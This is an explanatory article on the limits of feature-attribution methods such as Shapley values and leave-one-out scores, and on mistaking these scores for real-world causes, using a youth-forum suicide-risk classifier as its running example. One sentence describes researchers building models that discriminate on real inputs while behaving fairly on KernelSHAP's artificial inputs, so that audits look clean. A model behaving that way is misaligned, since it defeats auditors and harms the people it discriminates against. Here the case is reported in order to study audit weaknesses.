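Replacing the sentence about Paris with the one about snow doesn't change the answer, so this test measures no effect. Replacing it with the sentence about Tokyo does change the answer. A score near zero under one kind of removal therefore doesn't show that a document has no effect on the model's answer. The model also outputs "context" for the sentence about Paris, although its answer would have been the same without that sentence.

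Afendulev and colleagues then tested what the report depends on. They edited the models' stored results for earlier tokens after the models had answered but before asking them about the source. Deleting or replacing the stored results for the document never changed the report, even though the models could quote the replacement document.

Next, they took pairs of runs with the same question and answer but different documents, and copied the stored results for the question and answer from one run to the other. The report always changed to match the run the results came from, except on paragraphs from Wikipedia, where it did so in 97.2 to 100 per cent of cases. The report therefore depends on information the model computed while answering, not on a fresh reading of the document.

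On the two smaller models, they also calculated the average difference between the stored results for supporting and irrelevant documents. Shifting the stored results by three times this difference reversed 98.9 to 100 per cent of reports, while random shifts of the same size reversed at most 1.1 per cent. Applying a smaller shift while the model was answering changed which source the answer came from in 51 to 85 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the direction. Random shifts did so in at most 4.1 per cent of cases, except in one condition where the figure reached 24 per cent.

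This is good evidence that something in the earlier computation causes the report, but it doesn't establish that the report is accurate. The stored information may record that a supporting document was available, that the model used it, or both, and the experiments don't distinguish between these possibilities. The main results also include only runs in which the model gave the expected answer and report before any editing. A model could therefore report "context" even when the score is zero, so neither the report nor the score can be used to check the other.

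### When an irrelevant feature gets the higher score

Joao Marques-Silva and his colleagues object to Shapley values on logical grounds. They call a set of features sufficient if fixing those features at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the others take. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would no longer be sufficient if any feature were removed.

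Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with two features, each of which can be 0 or 1:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input to explain is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1. Fixing x₁ at 1 guarantees an output of 1, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is irrelevant. The value function averages the output over all values of the missing features, which gives v(∅) = 0.75, v({1}) = 1, v({2}) = 1.25 and v({1, 2}) = 1. The Shapley values are then

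φ₁ = ½ (1 − 0.75) + ½ (1 − 1.25) = 0,

φ₂ = ½ (1.25 − 0.75) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.25.

The relevant feature, x₁, gets a score of zero, and the irrelevant feature, x₂, gets all of the attribution. Leave-one-out scores do better here, with −0.25 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

The same can happen with posts. Suppose a classifier returns 0.50 for an empty history, 0.70 for post 2 alone, and 0.60 whenever post 1 is present. Post 1 alone determines the output for the full history, but its Shapley value is 0, while post 2's is 0.10.

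Earlier papers developed the objection for classifiers. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, described a four-feature decision tree in which the only irrelevant feature had the largest absolute Shapley value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proved that an irrelevant feature can outscore a relevant one in Boolean functions with any number of variables. It did not establish how common such functions are. Létoffé and colleagues also describe examples with continuous outputs, so the problem doesn't depend on sudden jumps in the output.

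Their solution keeps the Shapley formula but sets a coalition's value to 1 if it is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the two-feature example, x₁ then gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. They compared the resulting feature rankings with ordinary SHAP's on 11 datasets, using a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top features. They report "essentially no correlation", which overstates the result, because average agreement was 0 for images of handwritten digits but 0.84 for a small dataset of iris flowers.

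These examples are correct, but they show a problem with Shapley values only if the scores are meant to measure logical relevance. A Shapley value measures an average change in output. In the example, learning that x₂ = 1 before knowing x₁ raises the expected output by 0.50, and learning it afterwards changes nothing, so the average is 0.25. Logical relevance is also limited, because a feature counts as relevant even if it matters only in one very rare combination, and a feature that greatly changes a class's probability can count as irrelevant if the predicted class stays the same. The examples do rule out the common inference that an item with a Shapley value of zero has no effect on the model.

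### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether scores can reveal how a model would respond to a change in a feature. Their theorem covers methods with two properties, which SHAP and integrated gradients both have. The scores must add up to the difference between the output and its baseline average, which is efficiency under another name (the paper calls it completeness). And if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score must depend only on its own function. The theorem also needs three conditions:

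- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the question is about the model's behaviour within a chosen range.
- The baseline, the set of reference inputs that the method compares against, includes values of the feature outside that range.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question inside the range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this condition.

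Under these conditions, no rule that uses only the scores can reliably distinguish any two behaviours within the range. If a rule correctly identifies the first behaviour at least 90 per cent of the time for every model that has it, then it identifies the second behaviour at most 10 per cent of the time for some models that have it, which is no better than guessing without looking at the model.

Suppose a lender's model uses only income. It gives an applicant who earns $50,000 a 0.60 probability of approval, and the baseline is an income of $20,000, where the probability is 0.20. The score for income has to be 0.40, the difference between the two probabilities, whether the probability is rising or falling with income around $50,000. The applicant therefore can't tell from the score whether a slightly higher income would help.

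The theorem is about the worst case, and a trained model may be easier to interpret than the worst model in its class. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore studied a simple family of random curves, and found that the sign of the score differed from the sign of the slope between 25 and 50 per cent of the time. They also trained neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They tested whether the scores could predict if increasing a feature would raise the output more than decreasing it, and whether they could identify features to which the output was sensitive. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but not on images.

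Part of the poor result on the first task comes from the rule used in the experiments, which took a higher score as evidence that increasing the feature would raise the output, as some applications do. But in a linear model the score is w(x − b), the feature's weight times its difference from the baseline. With a positive weight, the score is negative whenever x is below b, even though increasing the feature would raise the output. This may explain why integrated gradients generally did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum, since x − b is then never negative. The theorem doesn't depend on this rule, because it covers every rule based on the scores.

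The theorem doesn't apply directly to posts or documents that are either present or absent, because its first condition requires a continuous range. But Shapley values have a similar limitation, because they can be the same for posts that repeat one fact and posts that work only together. In a history of 30 posts, the effect of deleting a post from the full history gets only one thirtieth of the weight in that post's Shapley value.

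Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then running the model on inputs that answer it. They estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect a model whose output is sensitive to ten pixels more than 90 per cent of the time, if the output can't change too steeply. The question is often much easier to answer for items. One additional run shows what a deterministic model returns without a particular post or group of posts.

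### Inferences that survive

Correctly computed scores still support several conclusions, but only for the chosen output and kind of removal. A nonzero leave-one-out score means the output for the full input depends on the item. A nonzero Shapley or Banzhaf value means adding the item changes the output for at least one coalition. Because an average can't exceed its largest term, an item with a value of 0.20 must raise the output by at least 0.20 when added to some coalition, though that coalition may be unlike any real input.

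An item can matter and still have a Shapley value of zero, because its positive and negative marginal contributions can cancel. In the example with two posts, post 1 adds 0.10 in one order and subtracts 0.10 in the other. Permutation sampling already computes the individual contributions, so an analyst can check them for cancellation without running the model again.

When every document has a leave-one-out score near zero, the outputs with all the documents and with none help to explain why. If the output is the probability of the correct answer:

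| With no documents | With all documents | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| low | high | the documents matter together, and the others can replace any one of them |
| high | high | the model doesn't need the documents for this answer, but might follow them if they contradicted it |
| high | low | several documents mislead the model, and removing one isn't enough to correct it |
| low | low | the documents don't help, or their effects cancel |

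In the second row, replacing the documents with ones that state a different answer shows whether the model would follow the new ones. It doesn't show whether the model read the original answer from the documents or recalled it, because the output is the same either way.

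## Reading scores as causes in the world

Suppose a forum classifier returns 0.60 for a user's history, and 0.40 when a post about school being too much is missing. This result can lead to three different claims:

- Removing the post changes the classifier's output.
- The trouble at school is what the classifier responds to in the post.
- The trouble at school helped to bring about the user's suicidal thoughts.

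The two runs establish only the claim about the output. Establishing the claim about the post's content requires controlled rewriting of the post, and establishing the claim about the user's life requires a causal study of people.

### Rewriting the post and studying the person

Deleting a post removes its topic, tone and length all at once. Rewriting can change one of these and keep the others. Suppose an analyst writes four versions of the post, all equally long, and gets these outputs:

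| | Overwhelmed tone | Calm tone |
|---|---|---|
| About school | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| About football | 0.58 | 0.40 |

Changing the topic lowers the output by 0.02, while changing the tone lowers it by 0.18. The post's leave-one-out score of 0.20 is correct, but the classifier is responding mostly to the tone. The result for each combination of topic and tone should be an average over several wordings, because the effect of a word can depend on the text around it. Someone who hasn't seen the outputs should also check that the versions differ only as intended.

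The claim about the user's life compares what happened with what would have happened if school had been easier. Running the classifier can't test this claim, because it doesn't change the user's life. Researchers could offer extra support at randomly chosen schools and compare how many pupils later have suicidal thoughts. They could also follow pupils who were similar until some began to struggle at school, but this evidence would be weaker because the pupils may already have differed in unrecorded ways.

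Either study would have to measure suicidal thoughts directly. Blum and colleagues labelled users for their forum classifier by whether they wrote about suicidal thoughts or behaviour on the forum, and they note that users who don't write about these may still be at risk. They also used a separate model to detect these posts, so some labels are wrong.

### Conditional and interventional Shapley values

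Some Shapley values measure how the model uses a feature, while others also count what the feature reveals about the rest of the input. The difference lies in how the value function fills in missing features. The conditional version is

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ],

the average output over inputs in which the features in S have their current values. The interventional version is

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ],

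where the features in S keep their current values and the others take values from the data, whether or not those values normally occur together with x_S.

Suppose two features are always equal, each is 1 half the time, and the model outputs the first. For the input (1, 1):

| Features kept | Conditional v | Interventional v |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| first | 1 | 1 |
| second | 1 | 0.50 |
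| both | 1 | 1 |

In the conditional version, if we know the second feature is 1, we know the first is 1 too, so the output must be 1. Each feature's Shapley value is therefore ½ (1 − 0.50) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.25. In the interventional version, we learn nothing about the first feature by fixing the second, so the second gets 0 and the first gets ½ (1 − 0.50) + ½ (1 − 0.50) = 0.50.

Both versions sum to 0.50, so checking the sum can't show which one a paper used. They agree when the features are independent.

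### The case for intervening on the inputs

The example comes from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, who argue that the interventional version is the right one. They distinguish a person's actual characteristics from the numbers entered into the program. An analyst can change one of these numbers and leave the rest alone, even if the characteristics always occur together in real people. In the notation that Judea Pearl developed for causal questions, the interventional value function is

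E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ],

where "do" means setting the inputs to chosen values, as opposed to observing that they have those values. Y is the program's output and not an event in the person's life. The only causal fact this calculation needs is that the inputs determine the output, so it requires no knowledge of how the characteristics affect one another. For the same reason, it can't provide any such knowledge.

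Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages, but KernelSHAP approximates them by filling in missing features without regard to the ones kept. Janzing and colleagues consider this approximation the correct quantity and warn against "improving" the software to match the conditional definition more closely.

Their experiments add little to the argument. They used linear models and defined the correct score for a feature as its weight times the difference between its value and its average. Interventional values came closer to this score than conditional values did. But in a linear model the interventional Shapley value always equals that product, so the result follows from how they defined the correct score.

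### The case for staying true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) discusses this choice. People who prefer conditional values want to know what a feature reveals about the prediction, even if the model receives that information through another feature.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) connects this view with the search for proxies. Suppose a lender's model doesn't use ethnicity but does use postcodes, which are closely related to it. An auditor who includes ethnicity as a feature will find an interventional score of zero, because changing it never affects the output. The conditional score can be large, which alerts the auditor to a difference in how the model treats groups but could also lead someone to believe that the model uses ethnicity directly.

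A conditional score can also have the opposite sign from an input's effect on the output. In an example from Sundararajan and Najmi, the output is 100x + y, and the combinations (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally common. Raising y from 0 to 1 always adds 1 to the output. Yet the conditional Shapley value of y is about −7.9 for the input (1, 1) and about +16.1 for (1, 0), because observing that y is 0 means x must be 1, and x has a much larger effect.

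Sparse data causes another problem, especially for posts, because nearly every post has unique wording. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if every feature value in an input is unique in the data, conditioning on any one of them leaves only that input. Whichever feature joins first then gets the entire effect, so all features get equal scores. If a classifier returns 0.60 for a history of ten unique posts and 0.10 on average, each post gets a conditional score of 0.05, whatever its content. The normalised entropy of these scores is exactly 1, which could be mistaken for evidence that the classifier relies on all ten posts equally.

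To avoid this, an analyst could use a language model to write plausible substitutes for the missing posts, based on the ones kept. A post would then get credit for other posts that it makes the model more likely to write, and the scores would depend partly on how well the model imitates forum users.

### Other versions, and what a causal graph adds

Sundararajan and Najmi prefer a baseline version, which replaces missing features with those of one chosen input. A feature that the model ignores then always gets a score of zero. The baseline can also suit the purpose of the explanation. For example, when explaining a loan rejection, a baseline with the applicant's own age gives age a score of zero and assigns the credit to features the applicant can change.

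Even two interventional calculations can disagree. Suppose the output is the product of two features that are always equal, each being 1 half the time. If the analyst draws missing features together, as they occur in the data, each feature's score for the input (1, 1) is 0.25. If the analyst draws them separately, the average output falls from 0.50 to 0.25, and each feature's score is 0.375.

Two further versions use knowledge about causes. Frye, Feige and Rowat (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, average only over orders in which known causes join before their effects, which gives up the symmetry axiom. Knowing that one feature causes another is enough to rule out some orders, so the method doesn't require a complete causal graph (a diagram of which variables affect which). Heskes, Sijben and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep all the orders but change the value function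 so that setting a feature also changes the features it causes. This requires knowing the causal structure.

For the model that outputs the first of two equal features, these are the scores for the input (1, 1):

| Version | First feature, which the model uses | Second feature, which it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Interventional | 0.50 | 0 |
| Baseline of (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
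| Asymmetric, if the first causes the second | 0.50 | 0 |
| Asymmetric, if the second causes the first | 0 | 0.50 |
| Causal, if the first causes the second | 0.50 | 0 |
| Causal, if the second causes the first | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Causal, if something else causes both | 0.50 | 0 |

An asymmetric score can give all the credit to a feature that the model ignores. This makes sense for tracing a prediction back to its origins, but it would mislead someone who wants to know which features the model uses.

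Causal Shapley values still divide up the model's output, so even with a correct graph, they measure how a change in someone's circumstances would alter the prediction. The prediction can change when the person's actual risk doesn't. The graph also has to come from outside the model. If the analyst draws the arrow between two features in the wrong direction, the scores change, but the calculation doesn't reveal the mistake.

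### Kumar and colleagues' objections, and the replies

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between conditional and interventional values a catch-22. Conditional values require a model of how the features depend on one another, and they change when the analyst adds a redundant feature. Suppose feature A or feature B alone raises the output by 0.30, and both together raise it by 0.40, so each has a Shapley value of 0.20. Now add a feature C that always equals B:

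| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without C | 0.20 | 0.20 | – |
| With C | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The model still behaves the same way on real inputs, but A now gets less credit, and B and C together get more than B did alone. If B is a protected characteristic and C a harmless-looking equivalent, two fairness audits of the same model could produce different figures.

Interventional values avoid this modelling, but they require the model's output for combinations that never occur. If one feature is the product of two others, changing it alone creates an impossible input, and the model's output there may mean little. In 2020, Slack and colleagues exploited this by building models that discriminated on real inputs but behaved differently on the artificial ones KernelSHAP creates, so the explanations made the models look fair.

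Some objections apply to both versions. Suppose the output is the product of two independent features that each average zero, and their values are 10 and 0.1. Each feature is credited with half of the output, although one value is a hundred times larger than the other. This objection seems less damaging than Kumar and colleagues suggest, because replacing either feature with its average of zero reduces the output to zero. Equal scores accurately reflect the effect of that replacement, but a user can't tell from them which feature to change.

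These objections have partial replies. Asymmetric values can give a redundant feature zero if it is known to be an effect of another feature, leaving the other scores unchanged. Kumar and colleagues respond that the scores then depend heavily on how much the analyst already knows about the causes. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) reply that many apparent failures come from choices that authors don't state. On this view, it is correct for scores to change with the reference input, because each reference corresponds to a different question.

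That reply works well for the disagreement between versions, but it doesn't help with impossible inputs, because disclosing their use doesn't make the outputs more meaningful. For posts, the problem is smallest when only one post is missing, so a leave-one-out score is the safest basis for a claim about the output.

### One event behind several posts

A classifier can respond to a post's content, and predict well from it, even if what the post describes doesn't affect the outcome. Suppose bullying leads some users of a forum both to write about poor sleep and to disclose suicidal thoughts later, but nobody writes about the bullying itself.

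| | Disclosed later, among those who wrote about sleep | Disclosed later, among those who didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Bullied (200 users) | 48 of 160 (30%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Not bullied (800 users) | 4 of 80 (5%) | 36 of 720 (5%) |
| All users | 52 of 240 (22%) | 48 of 760 (6%) |

A classifier that reads only the posts should return 0.22 for users who write about sleep and 0.06 for the others. Deleting the post about sleep lowers its output by about 0.15, and carefully rewriting that post would confirm that the classifier responds to the mention of sleep. But among users with the same experience of bullying, those who write about poor sleep are no more likely to disclose. If poor sleep has no effect of its own, as these figures suggest, helping these users sleep would not prevent any of the disclosures.

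In a real dataset, the analyst would see only the bottom row. If bullied users also wrote about missing school and arguing with friends, all three posts could get similar scores, and someone might mistake one event for three causes. An event that leaves no trace in the text gets no score. Blum and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier can't capture sudden external events of this kind.

A post can even get a nonzero score when what it describes has no association with the outcome. Suppose complaints about school are a sign of risk except during exams, when everyone complains. A post mentioning exam week would then lower the classifier's output, because exams are a harmless explanation for the complaints. The post's negative score doesn't mean that exams reduce risk.

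### Timing mistaken for influence

On the youth forum, a user's highest-scoring post or reply often came only days before the disclosure, but whatever it describes didn't necessarily set off the crisis. The disclosure date is when a user first wrote about suicidal thoughts, which may have started weeks earlier. The thoughts could then have caused the high-scoring post. For example, someone who could no longer concentrate might have asked for help with school.

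The date of a post can also differ from the date of the event it describes. A user may write about something that happened a year ago, or about an argument months before it becomes serious. The order of the posts therefore doesn't establish the order of events, and even knowing the order of events wouldn't rule out a common cause such as bullying.

To study timing, researchers would need to ask users when the events and the thoughts began. Users who never made a disclosure have no disclosure date to count back from, so researchers would also need a comparable date for them. One option is to pair each user who made a disclosure with a similar user who was active on the day of the disclosure, and compare what both had written by then.

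### Who posts in the first place

A classifier trained on forum posts learns from people who chose to write there, and that choice can distort how their problems appear to be related. Suppose 20 per cent of 1,000 adolescents have trouble at school, 20 per cent have trouble at home, and the two are independent. Those with at least one of these problems join a forum, and the others don't. Trouble at home raises the chance of a later disclosure from 5 to 20 per cent, while trouble at school has no effect.

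| Forum users | Number | With trouble at home | Expected disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trouble at school | 200 | 40 | 16 (8%) |
| No trouble at school | 160 | 160 | 32 (20%) |

If users write about school but rarely about home, the classifier will learn that posts about school indicate lower risk. The score would accurately reflect the pattern among forum users, but trouble at school doesn't reduce anyone's risk. It only seems to reduce risk because users without trouble at school must have had another reason to join.

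The dataset from the Dutch youth forum has another selection effect. The classifier's input ends before a user's first disclosure, so users who disclose in their first post have no earlier posts to analyse. The scores therefore describe only users who wrote about other things first, whose problems may differ from those of users who disclose immediately.

### When a moderator acts on the highlighted post

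Blum and colleagues suggest that the system could alert moderators to users who may be at risk and point them to the most predictive posts. A highlighted post can help a moderator decide what to read first, but not what to do. Removing the post about school lowers the classifier's output without changing the user's situation. If moderators offer help with homework, they may miss the bullying.

The classifier's precision was also only 0.10, so about nine out of ten users it flagged never made a disclosure in the data. Each of them still has a highest-scoring post, and a moderator could easily come up with an explanation based on that post when there is no disclosure to explain.

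Studies of professional users make this risk more plausible. Kumar and colleagues describe interviews and a survey by Kaur and colleagues (2020), in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP measures but still relied on it to decide whether a model was ready for use. In Passi and Jackson (2018), managers judged a model useful because the features with the highest weights matched their expectations. A moderator could likewise find a post about a familiar problem, such as school, convincing because it matches what they expect.

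Acting on alerts also changes the data. If moderators contact users who write about school, and the contact helps, fewer of those users will later make a disclosure. A classifier trained on the new data may then learn that such posts indicate low risk. If moderators stop contacting these users as a result, the risk returns. Recording every contact would let researchers account for it in later training.

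A trial could test whether the alerts help. All flagged users would get support, but moderators would see the highlighted posts for only a random half of them. Comparing the two groups' later wellbeing would show the effect of highlighting. Blum and colleagues name three conditions for contacting users: the predictions must be precise enough, the contact must respect privacy norms, and it must be likely to reduce harm. Their study addresses only precision.

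### Three misreadings and a checklist

Sarpong and Commey list three statements that they say have appeared in published applied papers. They don't name the papers, so it's unclear how common the statements are.

They reject the sentence "Feature *i* caused the prediction" because most attribution methods measure associations. This is too strict when the score comes from removing the feature directly. If a deterministic classifier returns 0.60 with a post and 0.40 without it, the post did cause the higher output, in the ordinary sense that the output would otherwise have been lower. The sentence may be false for conditional scores, which can give credit to a feature that the model ignores.

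The score φᵢ measures how much the prediction changes when feature i has its actual value instead of its reference value, not how much it would change if the feature increased by 1 unit. In a linear model with a weight of 0.10, a feature value of 5 and an average of 3 as the reference, the score is 0.20, but one more unit adds only 0.10. It would be the same mistake to expect a second post about school to add as much as the first.

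The statement *"Feature i is more important than feature j for the underlying phenomenon"* moves from the model to the world. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) warns that importance in an inaccurate model need not reflect importance in the process that generated the data. The forum classifier has a balanced accuracy of only 0.73, so the two could easily differ. Better accuracy would not be enough to rule this out. In the bullying example, the classifier makes the best predictions possible from the posts, and its scores still point to sleep.

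Sarpong and Commey also propose a ten-item checklist for papers that report attributions. They offer it as a proposal and not as an agreed standard. For a history of posts, it would require the following:

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | the classifier, its training data, and whether the scores divide a probability or log-odds |
| 2. Features and display | whether the items are posts, sentences or words, and whether the scores are signed or absolute |
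| 3. Reference | an empty history, blank posts or posts by other people |
| 4. Value function | how missing posts are handled, including whether the averages are conditional or interventional |
| 5. Coalitions | which sets of posts the analyst ran, and how they were chosen |
| 6. Axioms | which properties the scores have, such as summing to the total |
| 7. Approximation | the number of runs, the random seeds and the uncertainty |
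| 8. Sanity check | whether the scores change when the model has random weights or trains on shuffled labels |
| 9. Faithfulness and stability | at least one measure of each |
| 10. Known failures | problems likely in this setting, such as repeated posts |

The checklist would have caught the gaps in the forum study's account of how it computed its scores. But a paper could complete all ten items and still claim that trouble at school causes suicidal thoughts. Causal misreading appears only among the known failures, and Sarpong and Commey suggest causal Shapley values with a causal graph as the remedy. Those values still explain the classifier's output, so a claim about people's lives would need evidence from people as well. A useful addition to the checklist would be an item for stating whether each conclusion is about the output, the content of a post or the person's life.

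The following pairs show how far each kind of evidence goes:

| Evidence | A sentence it permits | A sentence it does not permit |
|---|---|---|
| One deletion | "Without this post, the classifier would have returned 0.40 instead of 0.60." | "This post describes why the user is at risk." |
| Controlled rewriting | "The classifier responds more to the overwhelmed tone than to the topic of school." | "Feeling overwhelmed led to the disclosure." |
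| A nonzero conditional score | "This feature carries information about the prediction." | "The model uses this feature." |
| Changing the entry for ethnicity, with no effect on the output | "The model doesn't use this entry for these applicants." | "The model treats ethnic groups equally." |
| Dates of the top posts | "Of the users who made a disclosure, 23 per cent wrote their highest-scoring post or reply within the day before." | "The events in those posts set off the disclosures." |
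| Accurate predictions on new users of the same forum | "On this forum, histories like this one are more often followed by a disclosure." | "Preventing the events in these histories would prevent disclosures." |
| A randomised trial in which support at school reduces suicidal thoughts | "Offering this support reduced suicidal thoughts among these pupils." | "Trouble at school caused this particular user's suicidal thoughts." |
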